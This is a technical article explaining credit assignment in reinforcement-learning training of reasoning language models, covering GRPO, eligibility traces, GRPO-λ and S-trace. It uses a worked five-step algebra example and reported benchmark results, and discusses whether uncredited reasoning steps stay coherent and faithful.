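# Sparse credit assignment and the coherence of long reasoning chains

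## Credit, reward and coherence in multi-step reasoning

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later success or failure, is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. The problem is extreme for large language models that reason in writing, because they may write thousands of words before reaching an answer, and training usually gives them a single reward, for the answer alone. Sparse credit assignment directs that reward to the few steps that decided the outcome and weakens or withholds it for the others. This often raises accuracy, but it leaves most of the chain without a direct learning signal, and correct answers alone do not show that those steps still follow from one another.

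### How a model writes and earns a reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps in the same way before its answer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the length of these chains of steps at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

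*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in the usual way, as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices. The state is the question together with every token so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. Each transition only appends that token to the state, so the chosen token fully determines the next state. The reward is zero after every token except the last. "Markov" means that the future depends only on the present state, which is true here because the state is the entire text. Researchers often group the tokens of a line or sentence into a step and apply the same definitions to steps.

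The model receives the outcome reward, R, at the last token. R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When a program can check the answer, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential early example, learned from rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, with no human-written chains to imitate, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain and scalable but sparse, since they do not show which step caused the success or failure. The main alternative is to grade each step, often with a second model called a process reward model.

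### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

The value of a point in the chain is the expected final reward from there, if the current model continues:

V(sₜ) = E[R | sₜ]

Here sₜ is the state at point t, and E is the average over all the ways the model might continue. Because R is either 1 or 0, the value is the chance of success. One could estimate it by stopping the model partway through a solution and letting it finish from there 100 times. If 80 of the answers are right, the value at that point is about 0.80.

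The advantage of a step is the amount by which it raised or lowered the value:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The action aₜ is the step, and sₜ₊₁ is the state after it. Once the chain is complete, the value equals the reward. A decisive step is one with an advantage far from zero.

The policy gradient turns advantages into changes to the model. "Policy", written π, is the term for the model regarded as a rule for choosing actions, and J is its average reward:

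∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Moving the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. This gradient is multiplied by the advantage. As *DRACO* (2026) explains, a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged. Each training step samples many chains, adds up these products and moves the parameters slightly in the resulting direction.

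### A five-step example

Suppose a small model is asked for the sum of the cubes of two numbers whose sum is 20 and whose product is 91. It writes the correct solution below. Its chance of success is 0.30 before the first step; this and the later chances are invented for illustration.

| Step | Text | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numbers a and b, so a + b = 20 and ab = 91. | 0.30 | 0 |
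| 2 | Use a³ + b³ = (a + b)³ − 3ab(a + b). | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (a + b)³ = 20³ = 8,000. | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 3ab(a + b) = 3 × 91 × 20 = 5,460. | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | 8,000 − 5,460 = 2,540. | 1.00 | 0.2 |

In step 2, the model finds the identity that makes the problem easy, and most failed attempts go wrong by taking some other route. Step 5 removes the remaining risk, a slip in the subtraction. The other steps have zero advantage, meaning they were no better or worse than what the model would typically have written in their place, because the model nearly always gets them right at that point. They still matter, since step 5 needs the 5,460 from step 4. If the model had written a wrong number in step 4 and could not recover later, the chance of success would have dropped from 0.80 to 0, and step 4 would have had an advantage of −0.8.

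The five advantages sum to 0.7, the reward of 1 minus the initial chance of 0.30. This identity holds for every chain with a single reward at the end, because the intermediate values cancel when the changes are added up. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses it. Kazemnejad and colleagues found a similarly lopsided pattern when they estimated advantages on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, where most steps had little or no advantage.

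### What GRPO does with the 0.7

Computing the advantage of each step requires the value at each step, and classical methods train a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), partly because the value network is typically about as large as the model itself and partly because a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train accurately. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and compares their rewards:

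Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token of answer i receives the same advantage, Aᵢ. If 30% of the group succeed, the solution above scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.7 before the division, and each of its five steps receives 0.7. Every step of a failed answer receives −0.3. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this uniformity from the policy gradient and regard it as a failure of credit assignment, because the signal ranks whole answers but does not separate a critical step from filler. The signal is also zero when every answer in the group succeeds or every answer fails.

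Uniform credit is less crude, however, when averaged over many answers. Of all the answers that begin with step 1, 30% succeed, so step 1 receives 0.7 in 30% of cases and −0.3 in the rest. The average is 0, its true advantage. Of those that continue with step 2, 80% succeed, so the average credit is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5, also the true advantage. Step 3 averages 0.5 too, although its advantage is 0. But the other third steps that the model might have written after step 2 also receive 0.5 on average, and pushing all the options up together changes nothing, because their probabilities must still sum to one. Pang and Wang prove more generally that, with a large group, the expected GRPO update equals the update with correct advantages for each step, apart from a scaling factor.

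An actual training run samples only a few answers per question, and few of them share their opening steps, so the averaging is incomplete. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *InT* that training therefore discourages correct steps that happen to precede a mistake and reinforces irrelevant steps that precede a right answer, and that in chains of hundreds of steps this noise can overwhelm the signal. The wrongly discouraged part can be long, since more than 60% of first errors in the failed chains they examined came after the 50th step.

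### Sparse reward and sparse credit

Sparse reward is easily confused with sparse credit. A reward is sparse when it arrives rarely, here once, after the final answer. Credit is sparse when the learning method applies its signal to a few steps and withholds or weakens it for the others. GRPO has a sparse reward but dense credit, because it applies one number to every token. Grading every step makes the reward dense, however the method then uses the grades.

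Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, provide a clear case of sparse credit under an unchanged outcome reward. They selected tokens by their entropy, the model's uncertainty about which token comes next:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to the j-th token in its vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many are about equally likely. In more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on contest problems, over half had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Entropy was mostly high at words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", which open a new line of thought, and low at word endings and fragments of formulas. Wang and colleagues then trained models by updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with updating on all tokens, an 8-billion-parameter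 model did about as well, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.71 points higher on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 11.04 points higher on the 2025 AIME.

Entropy is only a proxy for advantage. A model may be uncertain between "thus" and "so" when the choice doesn't affect the answer, and it may be fully confident in a step that makes the answer wrong. Other methods estimate advantages directly or use eligibility traces, which keep a decaying record of recent decisions so that a later signal can change those decisions. In the example, strictly sparse credit would give 0.5 to step 2, 0.2 to step 5 and nothing to the rest. A method that kept only the most decisive step would train on step 2 alone.

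### Coherence, validity, utility and faithfulness

A chain of reasoning can be judged on several criteria besides whether its answer is correct, and researchers name these criteria inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort existing criteria into a taxonomy that includes coherence, validity and utility.

A chain is coherent if every premise used in a step comes from the question or an earlier step. If step 4 were deleted from the example, step 5 would subtract 5,460 from 8,000 even though 5,460 had not appeared before. Step 5 would then be incoherent but still valid, because the figure is correct and a reader could derive it. Coherence is partly a matter of judgment, since readers differ over which obvious steps a writer may omit. A step that misquotes a figure from the question also uses a premise that was not supplied, but Lee and Hockenmaier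 classify this error separately, under groundedness. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, use "coherence" more loosely to mean the absence of detectable errors.

Validity means that each step has no logical or arithmetic errors. If step 4 read "3 × 91 × 20 = 5,640", it would be coherent, because all its premises are in place, but invalid. If step 5 then read "8,000 − 5,640 = 2,540", a second error would cancel the first, and the chain would earn the full reward. Invalid chains with right answers are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which such chains reached 51.8% on olympiad-level questions.

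Utility is a step's contribution to reaching the right answer. The remark "20 is also divisible by 4", inserted after step 3, would be true and would follow from the question, but it would contribute nothing to the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier find that the term is used in two senses, which give different results for step 4 of the example. In the first sense, a step has utility if it belongs to a correct solution, as step 4 does. In the second, a step has utility if it raises value, the chance of success, which step 4 did not. Advantage therefore measures utility in this second, narrower sense, and a sound, necessary step can have an advantage of zero.

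A reasoning chain is faithful if its written steps reflect what the answer actually depended on. If the model recognises 7 and 13 in the question and settles on 2,540 before writing anything, the five steps would still be coherent and valid, but step 4 would be unfaithful because the answer never depended on it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes too. If one replaces 5,460 with 5,360 and lets the model continue, a model that relies on step 4 should answer 2,640. A chain can also be faithful and wrong, as when the model gets 5,640 instead of 5,460 and therefore answers 2,360. Many authors instead use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which Lee and Hockenmaier class under groundedness and validity.

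### Two expectations about uncredited steps

If training rewards only step 2 of a reasoning chain, it does not directly reinforce or discourage steps 1, 3 and 4, but it may still affect whether they stay sound. The same parameters produce every step, so an update that makes step 2 more likely may also change how the model writes the others. Drift is a change of this kind that nothing in the reward corrects.

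Uncredited steps may stay sound because the answer depends on them. If the model began to miscalculate step 4, its answers would fail, the step would get a negative advantage, and a method that tracks advantages would start to correct it. On this view, a step with zero credit needs no correction at present. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses this idea in an idealised model that picks each step from a fixed stock of operations. It compares the chance of success when the model takes a given step with the chance when it does not. It proves that if the correct steps raise that chance enough, outcome rewards alone lead to the correct chain, in a number of updates that grows with the square of the chain's length. Samineni and colleagues offer some evidence from a real but very small model. After GRPO training on grade-school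 problems, its correct answers more often rested on chains without detected errors, although the language model that checked for errors was only 57.8% accurate against human labels. Any such protection also extends only as far as the training problems. In Pang and Wang's experiments, a model that had learned to solve string puzzles by derivation did so on 85% of problems like those in training, but on fewer than half in three harder sets, where it often fell back on brute-force guessing.

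The steps may instead drift, because the reward depends on the answer and many changes to a chain leave the answer intact. The model might omit step 4 and state 5,460 without deriving it, or replace the calculation with "simplifying gives", and still earn the full reward. Barzilai and colleagues also allow that a model may earn rewards consistently while relying on incorrect intermediate steps, and that training can settle on a wrong procedure where correct steps have no advantage. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for such effects by cutting chains short at successive points and measuring how much the model's probability for its final answer still had to change. After RLVR, the influence of the chain on the answer had fallen in 19 of 40 tasks, and it rose reliably only where accuracy had improved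 by more than 50 points. That training did not single out any steps for credit, so the result applies to outcome rewards in general. Sparse credit could worsen the problem, since a method that selects tokens by entropy would pass over an arithmetic error that the model writes with confidence, even if the error makes the answer wrong.

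## Eligibility traces and their use in training language models

An eligibility trace is a decaying record of a learner's recent decisions. When an outcome is better or worse than the learner estimated, the algorithm adjusts each past decision in proportion to its trace, so it can correct many earlier decisions after a single surprise. Reinforcement learning has used traces since the 1980s, and researchers have recently adapted them to language models to replace GRPO's uniform credit. The adapted methods often raise accuracy. They also omit the step-by-step value estimates that classical traces rely on, so their traces weight tokens by position in the answer.

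### Origins

In 1972 A. Harry Klopf proposed that a connection between two nerve cells becomes eligible for change for a short time after it helps to make a cell fire. A reward or punishment arriving in that time would strengthen or weaken the connection. Neuroscientists later found evidence of these eligibility traces in real synapses. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used the idea in a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal-difference learning introduced TD(λ), the form of traces that most later algorithms use.

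### The TD error and the trace

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects an estimate of value by comparing it with the next estimate, so it does not have to wait for the final outcome. The difference is the TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V is the learner's current estimate of value, rₜ is the reward that follows step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Training on reasoning problems usually sets γ to 1. In a reasoning chain rₜ is zero until the last step, so the TD error is the change in the estimated chance of success. At the last step the actual reward replaces the next estimate. If the estimates are exact, the TD error of a step equals its advantage.

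The simplest algorithm, TD(0), uses each error to correct only the state just before it. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that collects a key, later opens a door with it and finds an unexpected reward. TD(0) raises the value of standing at the door, but the value of collecting the key rises only after further visits, because credit moves back one state at a time. In the paper's test, an agent wandered at random across a grid and received a reward in the far corner one time in five. After the first reward, in the seventh episode, TD(0) had changed its estimate only for the last square, while TD(λ) had changed its estimates along the whole route.

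TD(λ) achieves this with a trace, e. When the aim is to improve the model's choices directly, the rule is:

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

change in parameters = α δₜ eₜ

At each step the algorithm multiplies the old trace by γλ and adds the gradient of log π for the newest decision. It then computes the TD error and changes the parameters by the product of the step size α, the error and the trace. A decision made k steps ago therefore has weight (γλ)ᵏ when a new TD error arrives, and λ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how quickly that weight falls. To learn the values themselves, the algorithm uses the gradient of V(sₜ) instead of the gradient of log π.

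### Two ways of adding up the same credit

This rule is the backward view, because each new error reaches back to earlier decisions. In the forward view, one starts from a decision at step j and collects the errors that follow it:

Âⱼ = δⱼ + γλδⱼ₊₁ + (γλ)²δⱼ₊₂ + …

The sum is the generalized advantage estimate, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It is the standard way to compute credit in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives.

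The two views agree because they add up the same terms. Every pair of a decision j and a later or simultaneous error t contributes δₜ × (γλ)ᵗ⁻ʲ × ∇ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ). The backward view takes each error and adds the terms for decisions up to that point, while the forward view takes each decision and adds the terms for errors from that point on. The totals are identical as long as the parameters stay fixed while the chain unfolds, as they normally do for language models, because training updates them only after the answer is complete. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that when parameters change along the way, both views converge to the same solution, but their individual updates match only in some cases.

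The forward view also explains what λ does. Adding V(sⱼ) to Âⱼ gives the λ-return, a target for the value at step j:

Gⱼ = rⱼ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sⱼ₊₁) + λGⱼ₊₁]

At λ = 0 the target relies entirely on the next estimate. At λ = 1 it uses only the actual outcome, as Monte Carlo methods do. Values in between mix the two, giving less weight to estimates as λ rises.

### The five-step example

With exact value estimates, the TD errors in the sum-of-cubes solution equal the advantages, which are 0.5 at step 2, 0.2 at step 5 and zero elsewhere. With γ = 1, three settings of λ distribute them as follows.

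| Step | TD error | Credit at λ = 0 | Credit at λ = 0.9 | Credit at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At λ = 0.9, step 1 has a trace of 0.9 when the first error arrives and 0.9⁴ = 0.66 when the second arrives, so its credit is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.58. Step 1 named the two numbers a and b, which changed nothing. It receives this credit only because it came just before the step that found the identity.

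If the value estimates are exact, the misplaced credit is noise rather than systematic error. As with GRPO's uniform credit, it cancels over many chains, and the credit given to step 1 averages to its true advantage of zero. The best setting is then λ = 0, because it gives the same average with less noise.

Real value estimates are far from exact, especially early in training. Suppose a value network starts by estimating the chance of success as 0.5 everywhere. The only TD error is then 0.5, at step 5. At λ = 0, step 2 receives no credit, even though it decided the outcome. At λ = 0.9 it receives 0.36, and at λ = 1 it receives the full 0.5. A higher λ makes the learner less sensitive to bad estimates but adds more noise from later steps in the chain.

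### How quickly a trace fades

The example has five steps, but a model may write thousands of tokens. If the trace decays at each token, the remaining weight depends heavily on λ.

| Distance back | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 tokens | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 tokens | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

At λ = 0.9, half the trace is gone after seven tokens, so an error in the final line has practically no effect on the credit assigned to a decision made a page earlier. Keeping half the trace after 10,000 tokens would require a λ of about 0.99993. Almost every token would then receive nearly all the credit for the later outcome, leaving little advantage over plain outcome rewards. Applying the decay once per line instead of once per token helps, since 1,000 tokens may make up only 20 lines, after which 12% of the trace remains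 at λ = 0.9.

A deeper problem is that eligibility traces assign credit by closeness in time. In a mathematical solution, the choice of method at the start often matters more than anything in the last hundred tokens. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) criticises traces for this reliance on timing and calls the traditional kind "woefully insufficient" for problems of modern scale.

### Expected and selective traces

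Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed replacing the trace of the path taken with the average trace over all paths that lead to the current state. In their example, an agent that finds a reward behind a door would also give credit to picking up a spare key, even if it had used the other key this time. They prove that these expected traces don't change the average update or increase the variance of the updates, and that they reduce the variance when different paths lead to the same state.

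That last condition limits the use of expected traces for language models. The state of a reasoning chain contains every token so far, so only one path leads to it, and the expected trace equals the ordinary one. Expected traces could help only if the algorithm treated similar texts as the same state. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version that might allow this, because it predicts the expected trace from a network's internal representation of the state.

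Selective traces are closer to the idea of sparse credit. Chelu, Borsa and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Credit Assignment*, multiply each state's entry in the trace by a weight ω:

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + ω(sₜ)∇V(sₜ)

If ω is zero for a state, later errors do not correct its estimate, and the network learns it "solely via generalization, if at all". Similarly, only changes to shared parameters can affect an uncredited step in a reasoning chain.

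Chelu and colleagues tested selection on the video game Ms. Pac-Man by replacing about half of the screen images with random noise. An algorithm that weighted all moments equally did far worse than on the clean game. When it gave the noisy moments zero weight and adjusted λ to match, it recovered its original score. But Chelu and colleagues supplied a correct label for every noisy image, so the experiment shows that selection helps when the moments to ignore are already known. They leave open how to find the best weights.

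They also found that careless selection of which states to correct can make learning fail entirely. Suppose there are no rewards and a single parameter, w, sets the estimated values of two states to w and 2w. An algorithm that corrects only the first state computes a TD error of 2γw − w when it moves from the first state to the second. If w is positive and γ exceeds 0.5, this error is positive, so each update increases w and makes the next error larger, and the estimates grow without limit. Corrections at the second state would have pulled w back down. This failure affects value networks that learn from their own estimates. It does not directly apply to GRPO, which learns from actual rewards, but it shows how leaving some states uncorrected can damage the estimates for others.

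Their remedy ties the decay of the trace to the weights:

γλₜ = 1 − (1 − β)ωₜ

When every weight is either 0 or 1, the trace keeps its full strength at ignored states and shrinks by the factor β at selected ones. Suppose the weights in the five-step example select steps 2 and 5, and β is 0.9. The final error of 0.2 is then multiplied by 0.9 instead of 0.73 when it reaches step 2. Step 2 receives 0.68, step 5 receives 0.20 and the other steps receive nothing. Because the trace shrinks only at selected steps, a long calculation between two decisive steps no longer weakens the connection between them. In a task with four connected rooms, an agent with traces only at the doorways learned faster than one with ordinary traces, although it also had the advantage of ready-made routines for walking to each doorway.

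### Moving reward across the delay

Some methods assign the reward directly to the decision that produced it instead of using gradual decay. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay before a reward. RUDDER trains a network to predict the final reward at every point in a sequence, then uses each change in the prediction as an immediate reward. These rewards add up to the original total, so the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor, but good predictions make learning faster.

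In a reasoning chain, the ideal reward for each step is its advantage. A perfect predictor would assign 0.5 to step 2 and 0.2 to step 5, with the initial 0.30 making up the rest of the reward. Training the predictor is the hard part. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe an "explaining away" problem, in which actions that caused a reward receive none of it because later states already account for it. Reasoning chains are especially prone to this problem because the last line states the answer, so a network that reads the whole chain could predict the reward from that line alone. This is one reason to require a prediction at every point. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews later methods of this type, including one that divides the reward equally among all steps and so returns to uniform credit.

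Temporal value transport uses an agent's memory to assign credit to actions whose rewards come much later. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated building where it could pick up a key. The agent then spent a long period collecting apples for unrelated rewards before reaching a door that the key would open. It stored a record of each moment, and at the door it learned to retrieve its memory of the key, because that memory helped predict whether a reward would follow. When such a retrieval occurred, the algorithm added the value estimated at the door to the reward at the remembered moments, in proportion to how strongly the agent attended to each. Agents learned to collect the key reliably only with this addition.

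However, attention is only indirect evidence of cause. Hung and colleagues warn that a spurious retrieval can assign value to an irrelevant moment and bias the agent's behaviour. Their agent also did slightly worse on one task that needed no long-range credit assignment. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that Hung's method, unlike RUDDER, does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### GRPO-λ

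The methods above all need an estimate of expected future reward at each step. GRPO doesn't have one because it has no value network, but *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) still adds a trace to it. The paper starts with PPO's update in the backward view, which is a sum of TD errors multiplied by traces, and replaces every TD error with the answer's group-relative advantage, Â, which is the same at every token. It then builds the trace into GRPO's clipping rule. GRPO compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that generated the answer, and stops reinforcing the token when the ratio moves too far from 1. GRPO-λ replaces that ratio with a product of the ratios for the current and earlier tokens, in which more distant tokens count less. With λ = 0, the method reduces to GRPO.

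The substitution in the second stage is drastic. In the five-step example, the TD errors are 0, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.2, and GRPO-λ replaces each of them with their sum, 0.7. Parthasarathi and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that the value at the start exceeds the value at a later token by at most the probability that the model has already finished by then. This bound holds on average but can fail for an individual chain. If step 4 contains a fatal error, the value falls from 0.30 at the start to 0, even though the model could not have finished yet. Parthasarathi and colleagues also report that using the bound to correct the advantage made training worse.

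Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on four sets of mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. On average, GRPO-λ did better than GRPO in all four models. Mean accuracy rose from 33.4% with GRPO to 34.6% with GRPO-λ in one model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 33.5% to 36.3% in another, from 14.2% to 20.0% in a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 42.9% to 45.1% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Results varied between runs, and when one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models was trained on grade-school problems, GRPO reached 40.5% and beat all eight versions of GRPO-λ.

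Parthasarathi and colleagues also changed more than the trace. For GRPO-λ alone, they kept advantages from falling below −0.1, so training only weakly reduced the probability of tokens in failed answers. This kept training stable, but some of the improvement may come from the weaker penalty. The training answers were also at most 256 tokens long for the smaller models and 768 for the largest, far shorter than the chains in which credit assignment is hardest.

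### Why the trace becomes a weight on position

The effect of a constant advantage follows from the backward view. Write ξ for γλ, let T be the number of tokens in the answer, and ignore clipping. The total update is:

Σₜ Âeₜ = Â Σⱼ wⱼ ∇ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ)

wⱼ = 1 + ξ + … + ξᵀ⁻ʲ = (1 − ξᵀ⁻ʲ⁺¹) / (1 − ξ)

Token j appears once in its own trace and again, with decreasing weight, in the trace of every later token. Since each trace is multiplied by the same Â, the sum of these weights, wⱼ, depends only on how many tokens follow token j, not on what token j contributed.

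| Position of the token | Weight at ξ = 0.9 | Weight at ξ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10th from the end | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 50th from the end | 9.9 | 39.5 |
| 250th from the end | 10.0 | 91.9 |
| 1,000th from the end | 10.0 | 100.0 |

At ξ = 0.9, the weight is close to 10 everywhere except in the last few dozen tokens, so in a 1,000-token answer GRPO-λ gives nearly the same credit to the first line and the middle, and less to the end. In the short example, the weights fall from 4.10 at step 1 to 1 at step 5. Multiplying them by 0.7 gives step 1 a credit of 2.87, the largest in the chain, and step 5 only 0.70, although step 5 was decisive and step 1 was not.

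For answers of equal length, these weights scale the average credit at each position, which still has the right sign. They scale the noise by the same factor, so they do not help distinguish a decisive token from filler beside it.

The method often helps, possibly because a larger reward term makes GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model relatively weaker. Parthasarathi and colleagues observed more of this movement and suggest that it may aid learning. Making the whole update ten times larger has little effect by itself, because the usual optimisers for language models rescale updates by their recent size. The new clipping rule and the lighter weight on final tokens may also contribute.

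A comparison in the GRPO-λ paper supports this reading. An alternative version of the method multiplies each token's update by 1 + ξ + …, with one term for every token up to that point, so the weight rises towards the end of the answer instead of falling. At ξ = 0.99 and a length of 256 tokens, the first version gives the opening token about 92 times the weight of the last, and the alternative roughly reverses this. The two versions performed similarly on average. If the improvement came from giving credit to the right tokens, reversing the weights should have made a clear difference.

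### S-trace

Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, keep the constant advantage but let only some tokens build up a trace. Their method, S-trace, first changes how traces interact with clipping. When a token's probability has changed too much, clipping removes its direct update, and simply combining traces with clipping also removes the credit it would have received from later tokens. S-trace clips that credit using the later token's probability ratio instead, so the earlier token still receives credit from later tokens that are within the clipping limits.

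The second change is a mask based on token entropy. S-trace ranks the tokens of each answer by the model's uncertainty and sets ω to 1 for the top 20% and 0 for the rest. Only selected tokens enter the trace:

eₜ = ωₜ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ξeₜ₋₁

The update at token t adds ξeₜ₋₁ to the token's own gradient, then multiplies the sum by the probability ratio and Â. Every token therefore keeps the credit that GRPO would give it, and selected tokens receive extra credit from the tokens that follow. At ξ = 0.9, selected tokens have a weight of about 10 and the others have a weight of 1, except near the end of the answer. The selected fifth of tokens then holds about 71% of the total weight.

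If the mask selected step 2 in the five-step example, the methods would assign credit as follows, with λ = 0.9 and before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Step | True advantage | TD(λ) | GRPO | GRPO-λ | S-trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 2.87 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 1.33 | 0.70 |
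| 5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

S-trace emphasises the right step here only because the mask selected it. If the model had been more uncertain about how to phrase step 1, the extra credit would have gone there. Entropy determines where the extra credit goes, and the trace determines how much is given. Mou and colleagues prove that S-trace's treatment of clipping stays close to a simpler trace update when the model changes little between updates. But that simpler update already contains the constant advantage, so the proof does not connect the credits to the tokens' true contributions.

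S-trace is a mild form of sparse credit. Wang and colleagues gave low-entropy tokens no direct signal, whereas S-trace keeps GRPO's signal for them. If arithmetic errors at these tokens began to make a model's answers wrong, S-trace would still discourage the errors, but with a tenth of the weight it gives to uncertain tokens. An error that left the answer correct would still receive positive credit, as it does under GRPO.

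### How much S-trace gains, and from what

Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. For the two smaller models, they report pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right, averaged over five benchmarks. S-trace beat GRPO by 1.80 points with 1.7 billion parameters and by 6.17 points with 4 billion. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the averages for GRPO and for GRPO-λ at λ = 0.99 can be calculated from the differences they report. They tested GRPO-λ without the limit on negative advantages.

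| Method, Qwen3-4B | Tokens with extra weight | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 58.49 |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.9 | nearly all | 60.57 |
| S-trace, random mask | a random 20% | 61.06 |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.99 | nearly all | 63.79 |
| S-trace, entropy mask | the most uncertain 20% | 64.66 |

The entropy mask scores 3.60 points higher than the random mask, which supports Mou and colleagues' conclusion that entropy is a useful guide to which tokens deserve extra credit. But the random mask, which cannot identify decisive tokens, still beats GRPO by 2.57 points, so about 40% of S-trace's improvement over GRPO appears without informed selection. GRPO-λ with λ = 0.99, which does not select tokens, scores within a point of the full method. This comparison is less controlled because it also changes λ and the clipping rule, and on the 1.7-billion-parameter model GRPO-λ scored about half a point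 below GRPO.

The results show that selecting tokens by entropy works better than selecting them at random, but they do not establish whether S-trace finds decisive tokens. A direct test would estimate the advantages of the selected tokens, for instance with Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO. Mou and colleagues describe the entropy rule as heuristic.

The mask also made training more stable. Without it, the size of the gradient reached 27.76 at λ = 0.99 and 3.17 at λ = 0.9, and both runs were unstable. With the mask, it was 2.48 at λ = 0.9. The unmasked gradient was about nine times larger at λ = 0.99 than at 0.9, close to the tenfold difference in maximum position weight. Without the mask, λ = 0.9 gave better scores than 0.8 or 0.7, which Mou and colleagues attribute to credit reaching further back. Under a constant advantage, however, a higher λ mainly raises the weight of every token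 before the last few dozen, from about 3 at 0.7 to 10 at 0.9.

S-trace produced the shortest responses of the methods tested. Mou and colleagues suggest that unhelpful tokens accumulate near the end of a response, and that traces favour earlier tokens, which then lead to less rambling continuations. The position weights are consistent with this. Shorter responses may also explain some of the higher accuracy, because training cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and a solution cut off before its final answer receives no reward. However, shorter responses are not evidence of coherence, because a model can shorten a solution by dropping necessary calculations as well as idle remarks.

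At 8 billion parameters, the results were uneven. S-trace had the highest average on three difficult benchmarks, 49.22 against 46.63 for GRPO. It gained nearly 15 points on the 2025 AIME and 4 on BeyondAIME, a harder set, but on the 2024 AIME it scored 58.61 against GRPO's 69.58. GRPO-λ also scored below GRPO on the 2024 test, by a similar margin. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 11 points correspond to about three problems, and the gain on the 2025 test to four or five. The average improvement of 2.59 points is small compared with these swings.

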